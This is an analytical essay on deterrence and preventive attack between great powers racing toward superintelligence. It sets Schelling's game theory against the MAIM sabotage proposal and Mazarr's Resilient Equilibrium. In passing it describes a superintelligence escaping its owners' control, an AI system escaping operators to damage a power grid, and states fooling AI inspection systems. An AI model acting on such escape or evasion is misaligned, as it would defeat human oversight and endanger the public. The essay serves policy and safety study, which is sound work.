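# Unstable balance and stable peace in the logic of preemptive attack over advanced AI

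## What makes a balance stable or unstable

Deterrence means keeping another party from doing something by threatening to punish it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons to deter each other. Strategists now ask whether great powers will use deterrence against each other's artificial intelligence (AI) programmes, by threatening to sabotage or bomb a project before the rival finishes it. Such threats might hold everyone back from a race for dominance, but they might also leave each side permanently close to attacking.

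In one scenario, a government comes to believe that its main rival is months away from superintelligence. The rival is building it in computing centres that are above ground, at known locations, and within reach of the government's missiles and hackers. Attacking them could start a war, but if the government waits, by next year it could face an opponent that nobody can resist. The rival understands all this and has missiles and hackers of its own. Whether both sides hold back, and for how long, depends a great deal on what each would gain by attacking first.

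Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It gives two reasons why a state would fear a rival's attempt to build such a system: the rival may use it to acquire weapons and an economy that others cannot match, or may lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The political scientist Michael Mazarr rejects much of their strategy in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, but he takes the fear seriously. He writes that a great power may expect economic, technological and military subjugation if it thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence.

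A lead of months looks larger to anyone who expects an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. They estimate that even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Mazarr expects slower and more uneven progress, but a government may act on the fast forecast whether or not it is right.

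The balance also depends on how exposed AI projects are to attack. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers pack them into a few very large data centres that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily observe a national superintelligence project, that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that an attacker could target the cooling system or a nearby power plant instead of the chips. An insider could also quietly tamper with the training data. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the target is so compact. They count hundreds of AI-related sites in each country, more than either side could hit without nuclear weapons.

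### Preemptive and preventive attack

A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes the other side is about to attack. A preventive attack is a strike now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy separates the two by motive. A preemptor would rather avoid war, but thinks one is coming and wants the advantage of striking first. A preventer wants to fight soon because it expects that waiting would mean fighting on worse terms or making ever larger concessions to avoid war. Levy calls this reasoning "better now than later". Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive in this sense. Levy reads the thinking of German leaders in 1914 as preventive too, since they wanted a war to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

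Destroying a rival's data centres because they may produce superintelligence in six months is a preventive attack, though much of the writing on AI calls it preemptive. The distinction matters in practice because states with these two motives need different reassurance. A state considering preemption fears an imminent attack, and it can relax if it learns that no attack is coming or becomes confident that it would survive one. Neither does much to reassure a state that fears its rival's future strength. That state may fully believe that the rival has no hostile plans this year and still want to act while it can. Reassuring it requires changing what it expects of the future, for instance by slowing the shift in power or by giving it other ways to stay safe afterwards.

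### Three conditions that look alike in quiet times

In an unstable balance, neither side attacks, but a small change in beliefs or capabilities would make attacking first the best choice. Each side relies on its own readiness to go first. Egypt and Israel were in such a balance for ten years after the Suez war of 1956. In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On 5 June Israel struck, and within hours it destroyed most of Egypt's combat aircraft on the ground. Historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Either way, both air forces were exposed on their runways, and whichever side caught the other's aircraft on the ground would control the sky.

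Deterrence is stable when neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. This requires each side to have a secure second strike, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing a first strike. In the nuclear version, mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Strategists use the term crisis stability to describe how little reason a crisis gives either side to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union had a good deal of it in the later Cold War, when both kept missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find.

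In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used the gunfighters of television Westerns to explain the difference between stable and unstable balances. Either man could kill the other with his revolver, but the one who drew first survived, so each had reason to draw. If both had been sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would have gained by drawing first. Similarly, two nuclear powers that can obliterate each other reach a stable balance only when each could do so even after being struck first.

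Schelling drew some odd conclusions from this. The number of weapons is a poor guide to safety, since 200 bombers that an enemy cannot reach may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one in ten chance of surviving. A weapon that can kill only civilians, and cannot hit the other side's striking force, counts as defensive because its owner gains nothing by using it first. An accurate missile aimed at enemy missiles is dangerous because its owner can gain by striking first. Measures against surprise attack therefore protect weapons directly and people only indirectly. The superpowers came to accept something close to this reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which both sides limited their missile defences for fear that good defences would undo the balance.

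Stable peace is a stronger condition than either. Kenneth Boulding's 1978 book *Stable Peace* gave the standard definition, a situation in which war is so improbable that nobody involved takes it into account. The encyclopedia entry *Stable Peace*, by de Macedo Braga, Babo and Romaniuk, still starts from that definition. Boulding's companion term, unstable peace, is broader than it sounds. The encyclopedia entry *Unstable Peace* (2022) applies it to relationships in which peace is normal but decision-makers still regard armed conflict as possible, which would include both well-deterred rivals and rivals on the edge of war.

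George (2000), in *Democracy and Peace*, found Boulding's definition useful but not precise enough, and proposed a scale based on how much a peace depends on military threats. In a precarious peace, at least one state is dissatisfied with the status quo, and quiet is little more than a pause. Keeping it may take frequent "immediate deterrence", his term for the alerts, deployments and explicit threats of a crisis. He puts India and Pakistan in this category, along with Israel and the Arab states for most of their history. In a conditional peace, a standing threat, or "general deterrence", is usually enough to keep the peace, and crises are rare. His example is the Cold War, with its occasional crises over Berlin and Cuba. In a stable peace, neither side considers using or threatening force in any dispute.

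Relations between Britain and the United States illustrate that last condition under strain. George cites Stephen Rock's historical work on how Britain appeased the United States in the late nineteenth century and so removed the disputes that could have led to war. American power was overtaking British power at the time, and Levy lists the episode among the power shifts that passed without a preventive war. In 1956 the two governments quarrelled badly over the British attack on Egypt, and President Eisenhower forced a withdrawal by threatening economic sanctions, not military action. Such relationships can begin with cold calculation. Kupchan, in *How Enemies Become Friends*, finds that strategic necessity and unfavourable shifts in power set off the reconciliations that end in stable peace.

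George's scale measures how large a part threats play in keeping the peace, while Schelling's distinction depends on what a first striker would gain, so the two can give different pictures of the same rivalry. Around 1960 the superpowers had a conditional peace on George's scale, yet Schelling did not take it for granted that American bombers would survive a surprise attack. A long peace between two states is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis. George suggests a better test for stable peace, the top of his scale, which is whether either side has serious military contingency plans. If one side's armed forces are still preparing to use force against the other, the peace is probably not stable.

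By that test, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposed regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, could never be a stable peace, because it requires rivals to plan that sabotage. It might still be stable deterrence, or it might be an unstable balance that nobody has yet upset.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling used a story about a burglar to introduce an argument he had first circulated in 1958 as a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. A man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. He may also think the householder expects him to do this, and so on. Neither man has any basic reason to fire, but if surprise gives an advantage, each has a reason to fire before the other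 fires in self-defence.

A simple game shows when that reason becomes strong enough to act on. Two states each have a large AI project and the means to disable the other's. The scores below are for one of the states and are illustrative. Zero is the best result, and negative numbers are losses.

| | The rival waits | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| The state waits | 0 | −10 |
| The state strikes | −3 | −6 |

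If the state strikes alone, it disables the rival's project but faces reprisals and isolation. If it waits and the rival strikes, it loses its own project while the rival's continues. If both strike, both projects are destroyed and the two countries are in open conflict.

Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting has an expected score of −10p, and striking has an expected score of −3(1 − p) − 6p = −3 − 3p. Waiting is better when −10p > −3 − 3p, which means when p is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

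Schelling gives the general rule in a footnote. A state should hold back as long as the odds of an attack, p/(1 − p), are lower than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. In this game, a state that wrongly attacks loses 3 (it gets −3 instead of 0), and one that wrongly holds back loses 4 (it gets −10 instead of −6). A state should therefore hold back as long as the odds of an attack are below 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7.

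In an ordinary year, no sane government would put the chance of a surprise attack near the 43 per cent threshold. But if the rival faces the same scores, both sides do best to wait when each expects the other to wait, and to attack when each expects an attack, so either outcome can sustain itself. A crisis could move them from waiting to attacking, with no change in their weapons, if it persuaded each side that the other was frightened enough to attack. The balance is therefore unstable, even though it could last for decades.

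Suppose the state has backup sites and copies of its work, which raise its payoff from being struck while waiting to −7, with the other payoffs unchanged. Mistakenly failing to attack now loses it 1 instead of 4, so the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The state can wait at a much higher probability of attack, although it has no new weapon and the rival's intentions are the same. The pressure to preempt comes from the gap between the −7 from being struck while waiting and the −6 from a war in which both sides strike. If that gap closed, going first would bring no advantage over going second, and waiting would be best at any probability of attack short of certainty.

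If the rival is slowly pulling ahead, mutual waiting might be worth −2, with the other original numbers unchanged. Attacking a rival that would have waited then leaves the state only 1 worse off than waiting, instead of 3, and the threshold drops to 20 per cent. The state would still rather wait if it could be sure that the rival would too, so a strike would still be preemptive, but it would take much less fear of attack to prompt one. A slow loss of ground can therefore make a government jumpy about surprise attack, even when the loss alone would not lead it to fight.

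If the payoff when neither side strikes is −4, striking is the state's best choice whatever the rival does. Striking alone gives −3, which is better than −4, and striking is still better than waiting if the rival attacks. The state's motive is now purely preventive and no longer depends on fear of attack, so a hotline or a credible promise not to attack would not change it.

The rival's payoffs may still be the original ones, in which case it would prefer to wait. But if it can see that the other state scores mutual waiting at −4, it knows that an attack is coming, and it does better to strike (−6) than to wait (−10). One state's preventive motive has given the other a preemptive one. Levy observes that case studies of preventive war concentrate on the declining state and seldom examine whether the rising one thought of preempting the preventer, so there is little historical evidence of how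 often this happens. If both states believe they are falling behind, both strike and each ends with −6, when each would have had −4 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than restraint would have.

Secure retaliation can deter even a preventer. Suppose that neither side can disarm the other, so a state's payoff is −6 whether it strikes alone, is struck, or fights a full exchange. Keep the payoff for mutual waiting at −4. The state then gets −6 if it strikes and an expected payoff between −4 and −6 if it waits, depending on how likely the rival is to attack. Waiting is better unless the rival is certain to attack. A nuclear power may therefore have no good reason to fight a rival that is overtaking it, so long as it expects to lose less from being overtaken than from a war.

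Superintelligence could remove that last condition. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways in which advanced AI might prevent a secure second strike, including sensors that reveal submarines, methods for finding mobile missile launchers, and effective missile defences. A government that expects to lose its power to retaliate may judge waiting to be worse than war, and then today's secure forces no longer deter it. The vulnerability of data centres matters for a different reason. Attacking them leaves a nuclear state's deterrent intact, but it gives the attacker a low-risk way to act on a preventive motive if it thinks the victim will accept the loss.

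Governments find themselves at −4 less often than the game might suggest. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop either from getting nuclear weapons, and Levy says he can think of no war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient. Leaders are rarely sure how far they will fall behind, or what the rival will do with its advantage. Bismarck compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death. But Levy says the motive grows when the expected shift in power is large, permanent and fast, and when the rival is about to cross a threshold or make a sudden jump. Speed matters partly because it leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or strike a bargain. Superintelligence would meet all these conditions if it arrived as Hendrycks and colleagues picture it, but few of them if it arrived in many small steps and unevenly across fields, as Mazarr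 pictures it.

### When fear feeds on itself

The burglar story suggests that fear should multiply, because each person's fear makes the other more afraid. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understand their situation, and at first he found that it could not.

In his own game, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, a blunder, or a secret preference for war, and both players know both chances. Attacking is the better choice only if the other side's chance of attacking is above 50 per cent. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking without good reason, both still choose to wait. The risk lowers the value of the game for each of them, but mutual fear does not increase it. If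 one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks as well. Fear therefore leads to an attack only when at least one side's basic chance of attacking is already high enough to provoke the other.

The result is the same when the players move in turn, except that the risk accumulates over the turns. Schelling concludes that with enough danger per turn and enough turns to come, whoever moves first attacks at once. For example, a 5 per cent chance of an unprovoked attack each month adds up to about 43 per cent over eleven months, right at the threshold in the AI game above. A government may therefore tolerate a small risk for a few weeks but not over a long race.

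One source of the spiral is fear. If each man becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, and more frightened as the other becomes more likely to shoot, each man's fear can increase the other's. Schelling thought something similar could happen in governments even when every official is calm, because a government decides as a committee. Its members have different thresholds for attacking, and the decision may depend on who is in the room that day. As the apparent danger rises, a majority for attack becomes more likely.

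His most important case requires only an imperfect alarm. A warning system can miss an attacking aircraft or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that grows more worried about surprise attack will sensibly set its alarm to go off on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival then sees a more dangerous opponent and adjusts its own alarm.

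Whether the process settles down depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose, for illustration, that each state answers every extra point of danger from the other with half a point of its own. Each response is then smaller than the last, and an initial rise of 1 point on one side grows to about 1.33 points. If each answers with more than a full point, the danger never settles at any level. Schelling's condition for a stable outcome is that the product of the two response rates is less than 1. A stable outcome can still be bad, because both sides would be safer if both had left their alarms less sensitive. In his symmetrical model, two equally trustworthy rivals would do best with no alarms.

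Outsiders can make a balance less stable. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns, of the Australian National University, on how a mischievous third party might provoke a war between two others by an act whose authorship is unclear. That worry was somewhat far-fetched in the age of bombers, but it is less so when the attack is a computer intrusion that spoils a training run.

Schelling's remedies run against the instincts of most defence ministries. A state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, since this removes the other side's reason to preempt. For the same reason, the richer side may do well to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system. A state that is planning no attack also has reason to be less secretive, so that its rival can see this. Schelling credits the American "open skies" proposal of 1955, for mutual inspection from the air, with reflecting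 this idea.

An agreement to make alarms less sensitive is harder to enforce. Inspectors can look at radars and perhaps data centres, but they cannot inspect the rule leaders will use to interpret a doubtful signal, or how long those leaders will wait to be sure.

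## The case for a balance based on sabotage

Schelling wanted rivals to remove each other's reasons for striking first, chiefly by protecting the weapons they would retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want great powers to leave their largest AI projects open to sabotage. They argue that no government will stake its future on such a project if it knows that its rivals could and would wreck it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

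The two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because a state can still fire its missiles after losing a data centre, just as it can after losing a city.

### From threat to restraint

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the claim that a superintelligence endangers its owner's rivals whether or not the owner keeps control of it. An owner in control might overpower its rivals as easily as the Conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs.

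Hendrycks and Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, answer critics of the original strategy in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They worry less about any one weapon than about how fast the owner of a superintelligence could invent the next. They think no promise could remove rivals' fear. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured if the United States said its system was for peaceful use only.

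A rival does not have to work out whether a developer will lose or keep control of its AI, because both outcomes are dangerous. Even a government that thinks runaway AI is science fiction has a reason to act. A developer also cannot reassure its rivals by proving that its safety methods work, because it could use a system it controls against them. The reasoning is weaker when a controlled system is only somewhat better than everyone else's, because such a system threatens nobody's survival. This case is closer to what Mazarr expects.

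The next claim is that rivals could stop the project. Data centres are physically exposed, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. They think a powerful state could block those supply chains for months or years. A racer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs for research.

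Rivals must also be willing to act. The policy researchers Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that governments would see the danger early enough to consider anything so aggressive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. This is a good reason to expect that the means of sabotage will be ready, but a much weaker reason to expect that a head of government would order an attack on another nuclear power's industry.

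In the last step of the argument, a state considering a race expects its rivals to disable its project before completion, and concludes that it would spend money on a race and gain nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues direct this argument particularly at proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They think rival states would easily find such a project and sabotage it.

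In the game between two AI powers set out earlier, a state had a preventive reason to strike once the score for mutual waiting fell far enough below zero. MAIM is meant to keep that score near zero. As long as each state believes it can stop the other's bid for dominance, neither expects to fall hopelessly behind, and neither needs to attack a rival that is holding back. The preventive motive returns as soon as either suspects its sabotage would no longer work.

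### A default condition and a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, though they say in an appendix to their paper that they are not advocating attacks. They mean that deterrence follows from existing conditions, because AI projects are easy to spy on and disable, and governments have strong reasons to do both. States need no treaty to deter each other in this way, so long as they recognise their situation. Nuclear deterrence began in much the same way. The United States and the Soviet Union each built an arsenal for its own reasons and later found that neither could attack the other and survive.

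Their paper compares this with what governments could do instead: leave AI developers alone, agree to a voluntary moratorium, or try to win a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a moratorium without enforcement would give each side a reason to cheat, and that a bid for monopoly would provoke the sabotage they describe. In their view, states would end up with something like MAIM even if they set out to do something else.

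The meaning of MAIM has since shifted from a prediction about how governments behave to a proposal that governments would have to carry out. In the March 2025 paper, MAIM is a condition that great powers are already approaching. In the September 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as "unstructured preemption" and present MAIM as the framework that could make it steadier. Someone might accept the prediction and still doubt that the proposal would make things safer.

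The prediction has some outside support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several possible AI regimes, including one called "Threat of Sabotage", which it says may be a default. It adds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In all these cases, the attacker did not have to fear a nuclear reply against its own homeland. They show that states will sabotage a technology they fear when they can do so fairly safely, but not that the United States and China would do it to each other.

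Mazarr, writing in 2026, finds little sign that either country thinks in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. If he is right, the two countries do not yet share the recognition on which the default depends. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean, and they remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Such a forecast may also be partly self-fulfilling, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to prepare its own.

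### The escalation ladder

Strategists often picture a growing conflict as a ladder, with each rung more dangerous than the one below. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs in 1965. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one with five, beginning with espionage. They call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks".

| Rung | What happens | What the target learns |
|---|---|---|
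| Espionage | Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where | Nothing, if the spying succeeds |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders or hackers quietly make the project go badly | That something is wrong, though perhaps not that anyone caused it |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers visibly disrupt the project or the services it relies on | That somebody is prepared to interfere |
| Physical attack | Weapons damage or destroy data centres | That the attacker accepts a risk of war |
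| Wider hostilities | The attacker threatens or hits targets unrelated to AI | That the conflict has outgrown the project |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but include them because some leaders, if everything else had failed, might decide that letting a rival dominate or destroy the world would be worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* has a similar ladder, whose more extreme steps include attacking the chip supply chain and destroying data centres.

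The lower rungs of the escalation ladder carry little risk of war because the victim may never notice the sabotage, but this also makes them poor warnings. A developer whose training run disappoints may blame its own engineers, spend a few more months and try again. The sabotage slows that project, but it deters the next one only if developers come to treat sabotage as an ordinary hazard of their work. Physical attacks are unmistakable warnings, but they may start a war. A state that wants to warn a rival at tolerable risk must therefore rely heavily on open cyberattacks, which fall between the two.

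*Against racing to AGI* (2025) views MAIM favourably in one respect, since mutual deterrence slows both sides down where a race would speed them up. But it also considers a future in which AI-driven surveillance defeats covert sabotage and the leading projects become very resistant to cyberattack. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles alone, which it judges dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they have an alternative to missiles, but this would help only while the attackers kept pace with the defenders.

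### Measures to steady the balance

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to spell out the escalation ladder in advance and to make their readiness to use it common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on.

Suppose that China and the United States are in a naval crisis over Taiwan, and China finds an intruder in the network of one of its largest data centres. The intrusion could be the start of a war or a warning about an AI project. If the two governments have already discussed which AI work would provoke which kind of interference, China has some reason to read it as a warning. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks, including about red lines. An announced escalation ladder still depends on the honesty of the state that announces it, and a state planning a wider attack could announce one as cover.

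Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people, and the victim's government would face less pressure to retaliate in kind. But these milder consequences would also make a strike more tempting. In the earlier game, a state that attacked a rival which would have waited scored −3. If remote siting improved that to −2 and changed nothing else, the state should strike once the chance of a rival attack reached about 33 per cent, rather than about 43 per cent. MAIM depends on attacks having mild enough consequences for the threat to be believable, and this makes them easier to choose in a panic.

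The proposal to separate destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI has a milder form of the same tension. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services. This limits the economic damage of an attack and gives a rival a reason to comply. A threat deters only if the target believes it will be safe once it stops, so a state that gives up a dangerous project should be able to keep the rest of its AI industry. In practice the line may be hard to draw, because chips that run consumer services can be switched to AI research on the same day.

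Deterrence works on governments that weigh consequences and have something to lose. An extremist group with a large stock of advanced chips might not weigh consequences or have anything to lose, so an announced escalation ladder would do little to deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to keep chips from rogue actors by tracking the chips, stopping smuggling, and using security features that report a chip's location. Great powers can cooperate on this while they remain rivals. The United States benefits when Russia knows where its own fissile material is, and each AI power would likewise benefit if the other kept good track of its chips.

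The most ambitious measure is inspection. The threat of sabotage gives each state some leverage to demand inspections of the other's projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might do much of the inspecting. Such a system could examine a project's code and report only whether the project complied, without revealing secrets. They acknowledge that this is speculative. The inspected state would probably know the system thoroughly and have some control over what it saw, so the system would have to withstand a well-funded attempt to fool it.

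If inspection worked, it would ease the alarm problem that Schelling described, because better information would make both undetected bids for dominance and mistaken attacks rarer. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour formal understandings against hardening the largest projects, since hardening would weaken the threat of sabotage on which the balance depends.

Hendrycks and Khoja see these measures as stages. A minimal MAIM needs no new treaty and can begin with each state's own spies and hackers. A more stable one would have verification and enforcement, and they argue that deterrence would persuade states to build them. Wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt to development without some way to detect cheating and stop it. A practical difficulty is that the most dangerous period comes at the beginning, when each side can carry out sabotage but has not yet agreed to the inspections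 that would guide it.

### Preemption without retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel between MAIM and MAD is a teaching aid and that their argument rests on features of AI. Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate, while under MAIM it disables the project it fears before its rival can finish it. They call this preemption, but the March paper's term, "preventive sabotage", fits Levy's distinction better.

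MAD deters by threatening punishment that would outweigh any gain from the forbidden act, whereas MAIM deters mainly by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the complaint that MAIM lacks a secure second strike, which a state that intends to act first does not need.

MAIM also does not require identifying an attacker. Under MAD, a state has to know who fired before it can punish anyone, whereas a saboteur under MAIM already knows its target. A state racing to build advanced AI has reason to hold back if it expects somebody to sabotage its project, no matter who.

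MAIM would also be working as intended if states occasionally disabled an AI project, whereas a single nuclear launch would mean that MAD had failed. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off destabilising superintelligence projects only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable regime. If humanity eventually attempts an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues want it done in a controlled setting, after long preparation and under close oversight, without a race that pushes everyone to accept high risks.

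Mazarr agrees that MAIM differs from MAD but thinks the difference is a serious weakness of MAIM. In his view, the nuclear peace depended on secure retaliation, while MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy.

This objection is serious, but it overlooks a kind of retaliation that may be available under MAIM, even though MAIM does not rely on it. If one state disables another's AI project, the victim can do the same to the attacker soon afterwards, because its hackers and missiles are mostly outside the ruined data centre. An attack therefore gives little lasting advantage to a state with a large AI project to lose. This protection would weaken if governments came to depend on their most advanced AI systems for hacking and defence. One attack could then destroy both the victim's project and much of its ability to retaliate in kind, which would make striking first worthwhile.

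Attribution also matters more to the victim than Hendrycks and Khoja's argument suggests. A saboteur may not need the victim to know who did it, but the victim's leaders will want to know, and in a crisis they may blame the most obvious suspect, which Burns's mischievous third party could exploit.

### If the rival races anyway

The strategy would be fragile if its value depended on every threat succeeding. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the original paper, object that even a believable threat might not deter, because a state that halts its own AI development loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed the programme, and so may as well continue.

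Whether the threat of sabotage deters a bid for dominance depends heavily on how much the racer loses by trying. Suppose a successful bid is worth 10 to the racer, staying out is worth 0, and making the attempt subtracts 2 whether or not it succeeds. If q is the chance that rivals stop the project, the bid has an expected value of 10(1 − q) − 2, so it is worth making as long as q is below 80 per cent. If the attempt subtracts nothing, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, the bid is worth making unless rivals are certain to stop it.

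Hendrycks and Khoja answer by considering the worst case, a rival determined to build superintelligence no matter what. They argue that threats would still be useful because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. In the calculation, if protection takes another 3 off the bid's score and leaves q unchanged, the bid stops being worthwhile when q reaches 50 per cent instead of 80. But a racer buys protection to lower q. If protection lowers q from 90 per cent to 60 per cent, the bid still scores −1, and the racer should still stay out. If it lowers q to 40 per cent, the bid scores +1, and the threats have made the racer harder to stop as well as making the race more expensive.

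Threats could also change how the rival races. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to reserve the most severe threats for especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A rival that expects a harsher response to a recursion than to AI research under human direction has a reason to choose the slower path, even if it will not give up the goal. This may be their most useful argument, because the threat would need to change a government's methods rather than stop it. It also weakens the RAND objection, because a state that gives up one method keeps the rest of its programme.

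Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a rival keeps hardening its project, refuses inspections and ignores milder interference, other states will have ample confirmation that it is hostile and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". But a state with no plan to dominate anyone may also protect its data centres because its rivals have threatened them.

Suppose that 90 per cent of states seeking dominance would harden their projects, and that 30 per cent of other states would do so without being threatened. An observer who thinks a state is 50 per cent likely to be seeking dominance should raise that estimate to 75 per cent on seeing it harden its project. If threats of sabotage increase the share of other states that harden from 30 to 60 per cent, the same observation should raise the estimate only to 60 per cent. Refusing all talks and inspections would be better evidence of seeking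 dominance, though even a peaceful government may balk at letting a rival into its most valuable laboratories.

### Who is the aggressor?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues as calling the threat to sabotage a rival's AI development "unilateral and coercive". They reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the pursuit of total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and other states could regard it as an act of war. They argue that sabotage would be a proportionate attempt to keep some balance of power, especially against a project that might cancel out the nuclear deterrents those states rely on.

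The RAND description is literally accurate, because a state can make such a threat alone and does so to force another state's choice. The disagreement is over whether the coercion is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is strongest against a government that openly seeks to dominate the rest, but few governments would describe their projects that way. A government may want superintelligence to cure diseases, or because it fears that its rival will build it first, and the danger to others could be just as great. If two states race out of mutual fear, each can call the other the aggressor and claim a right to sabotage its project.

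Existing law provides little justification for sabotaging another state's AI project. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and training an AI system is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to follow strategic realities, which would make it easier for governments to justify sabotage to domestic and foreign audiences.

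If the first serious act of sabotage comes before the norm has changed, the victim will believe that it was doing lawful research and suffered an unprovoked attack. It will feel entitled to respond, and the saboteur, which thinks it acted in self-defence, will see the response as fresh aggression. Both governments could then escalate, each convinced that the other started it.

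## The case for restraint and resilience instead of threats to strike

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM would make such a clash more likely, because each government would have to decide whether to attack without knowing how close its rival was to superintelligence. They see no obvious threshold at which an attack becomes necessary. In their commentary, as quoted in Mazarr's later essay, they expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

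Suppose American intelligence reports that a Chinese laboratory has doubled its use of electricity and stopped publishing its research. The laboratory may have begun an intelligence recursion, or it may be preparing an ordinary commercial product. Waiting for better evidence is risky because, as Mazarr points out, whoever reaches superintelligence first could block any attack. The American government has a reason to act on weak evidence. Chinese leaders can foresee this, so they have a reason to hide the laboratory's work more thoroughly, which leaves the Americans with weaker evidence the next time.

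### A deterrent that can wait

A state with a secure second strike can wait before responding to a warning of attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Even if it had been true, the Soviet Union would still have had missile submarines at sea, so its leaders did not have to fire on a doubtful signal. Waiting is more dangerous under MAIM, because a government that waits for proof may find that the project has already succeeded and can no longer be sabotaged.

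Mazarr objects that MAIM's reliance on first strikes inverts the logic of MAD. He acknowledges that both superpowers explored first-strike weapons and doctrines, but says their senior leaders always recognised that large-scale nuclear strikes were futile.

But the first unified American nuclear war plan, which took effect in 1961, included an option to strike preemptively, and both sides later spent heavily on missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's silos. MAIM resembles this part of Cold War practice, which strategists seldom credit with keeping the peace, more than it resembles the submarines.

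The warning about a hair trigger is most persuasive when the weapon is a missile. If a government mistakenly used the quieter sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer, it would delay its rival by some months and cost it a good deal of money, but probably wouldn't start a war.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Because he expects AI power to arrive gradually, he worries less about one state suddenly disarming the others than about a growing number of separate dangers, such as someone designing a pathogen with an AI system's help, or a system escaping its operators and damaging a power grid. Few of these dangers would come from the other great power, and destroying its data centres would not remove them. Mazarr quotes with approval ChatGPT's summary of the strategy, which gives its central premise as the idea that confidence does more than coercion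 to reduce the incentive for preventive war. He proposes four ways to build that confidence.

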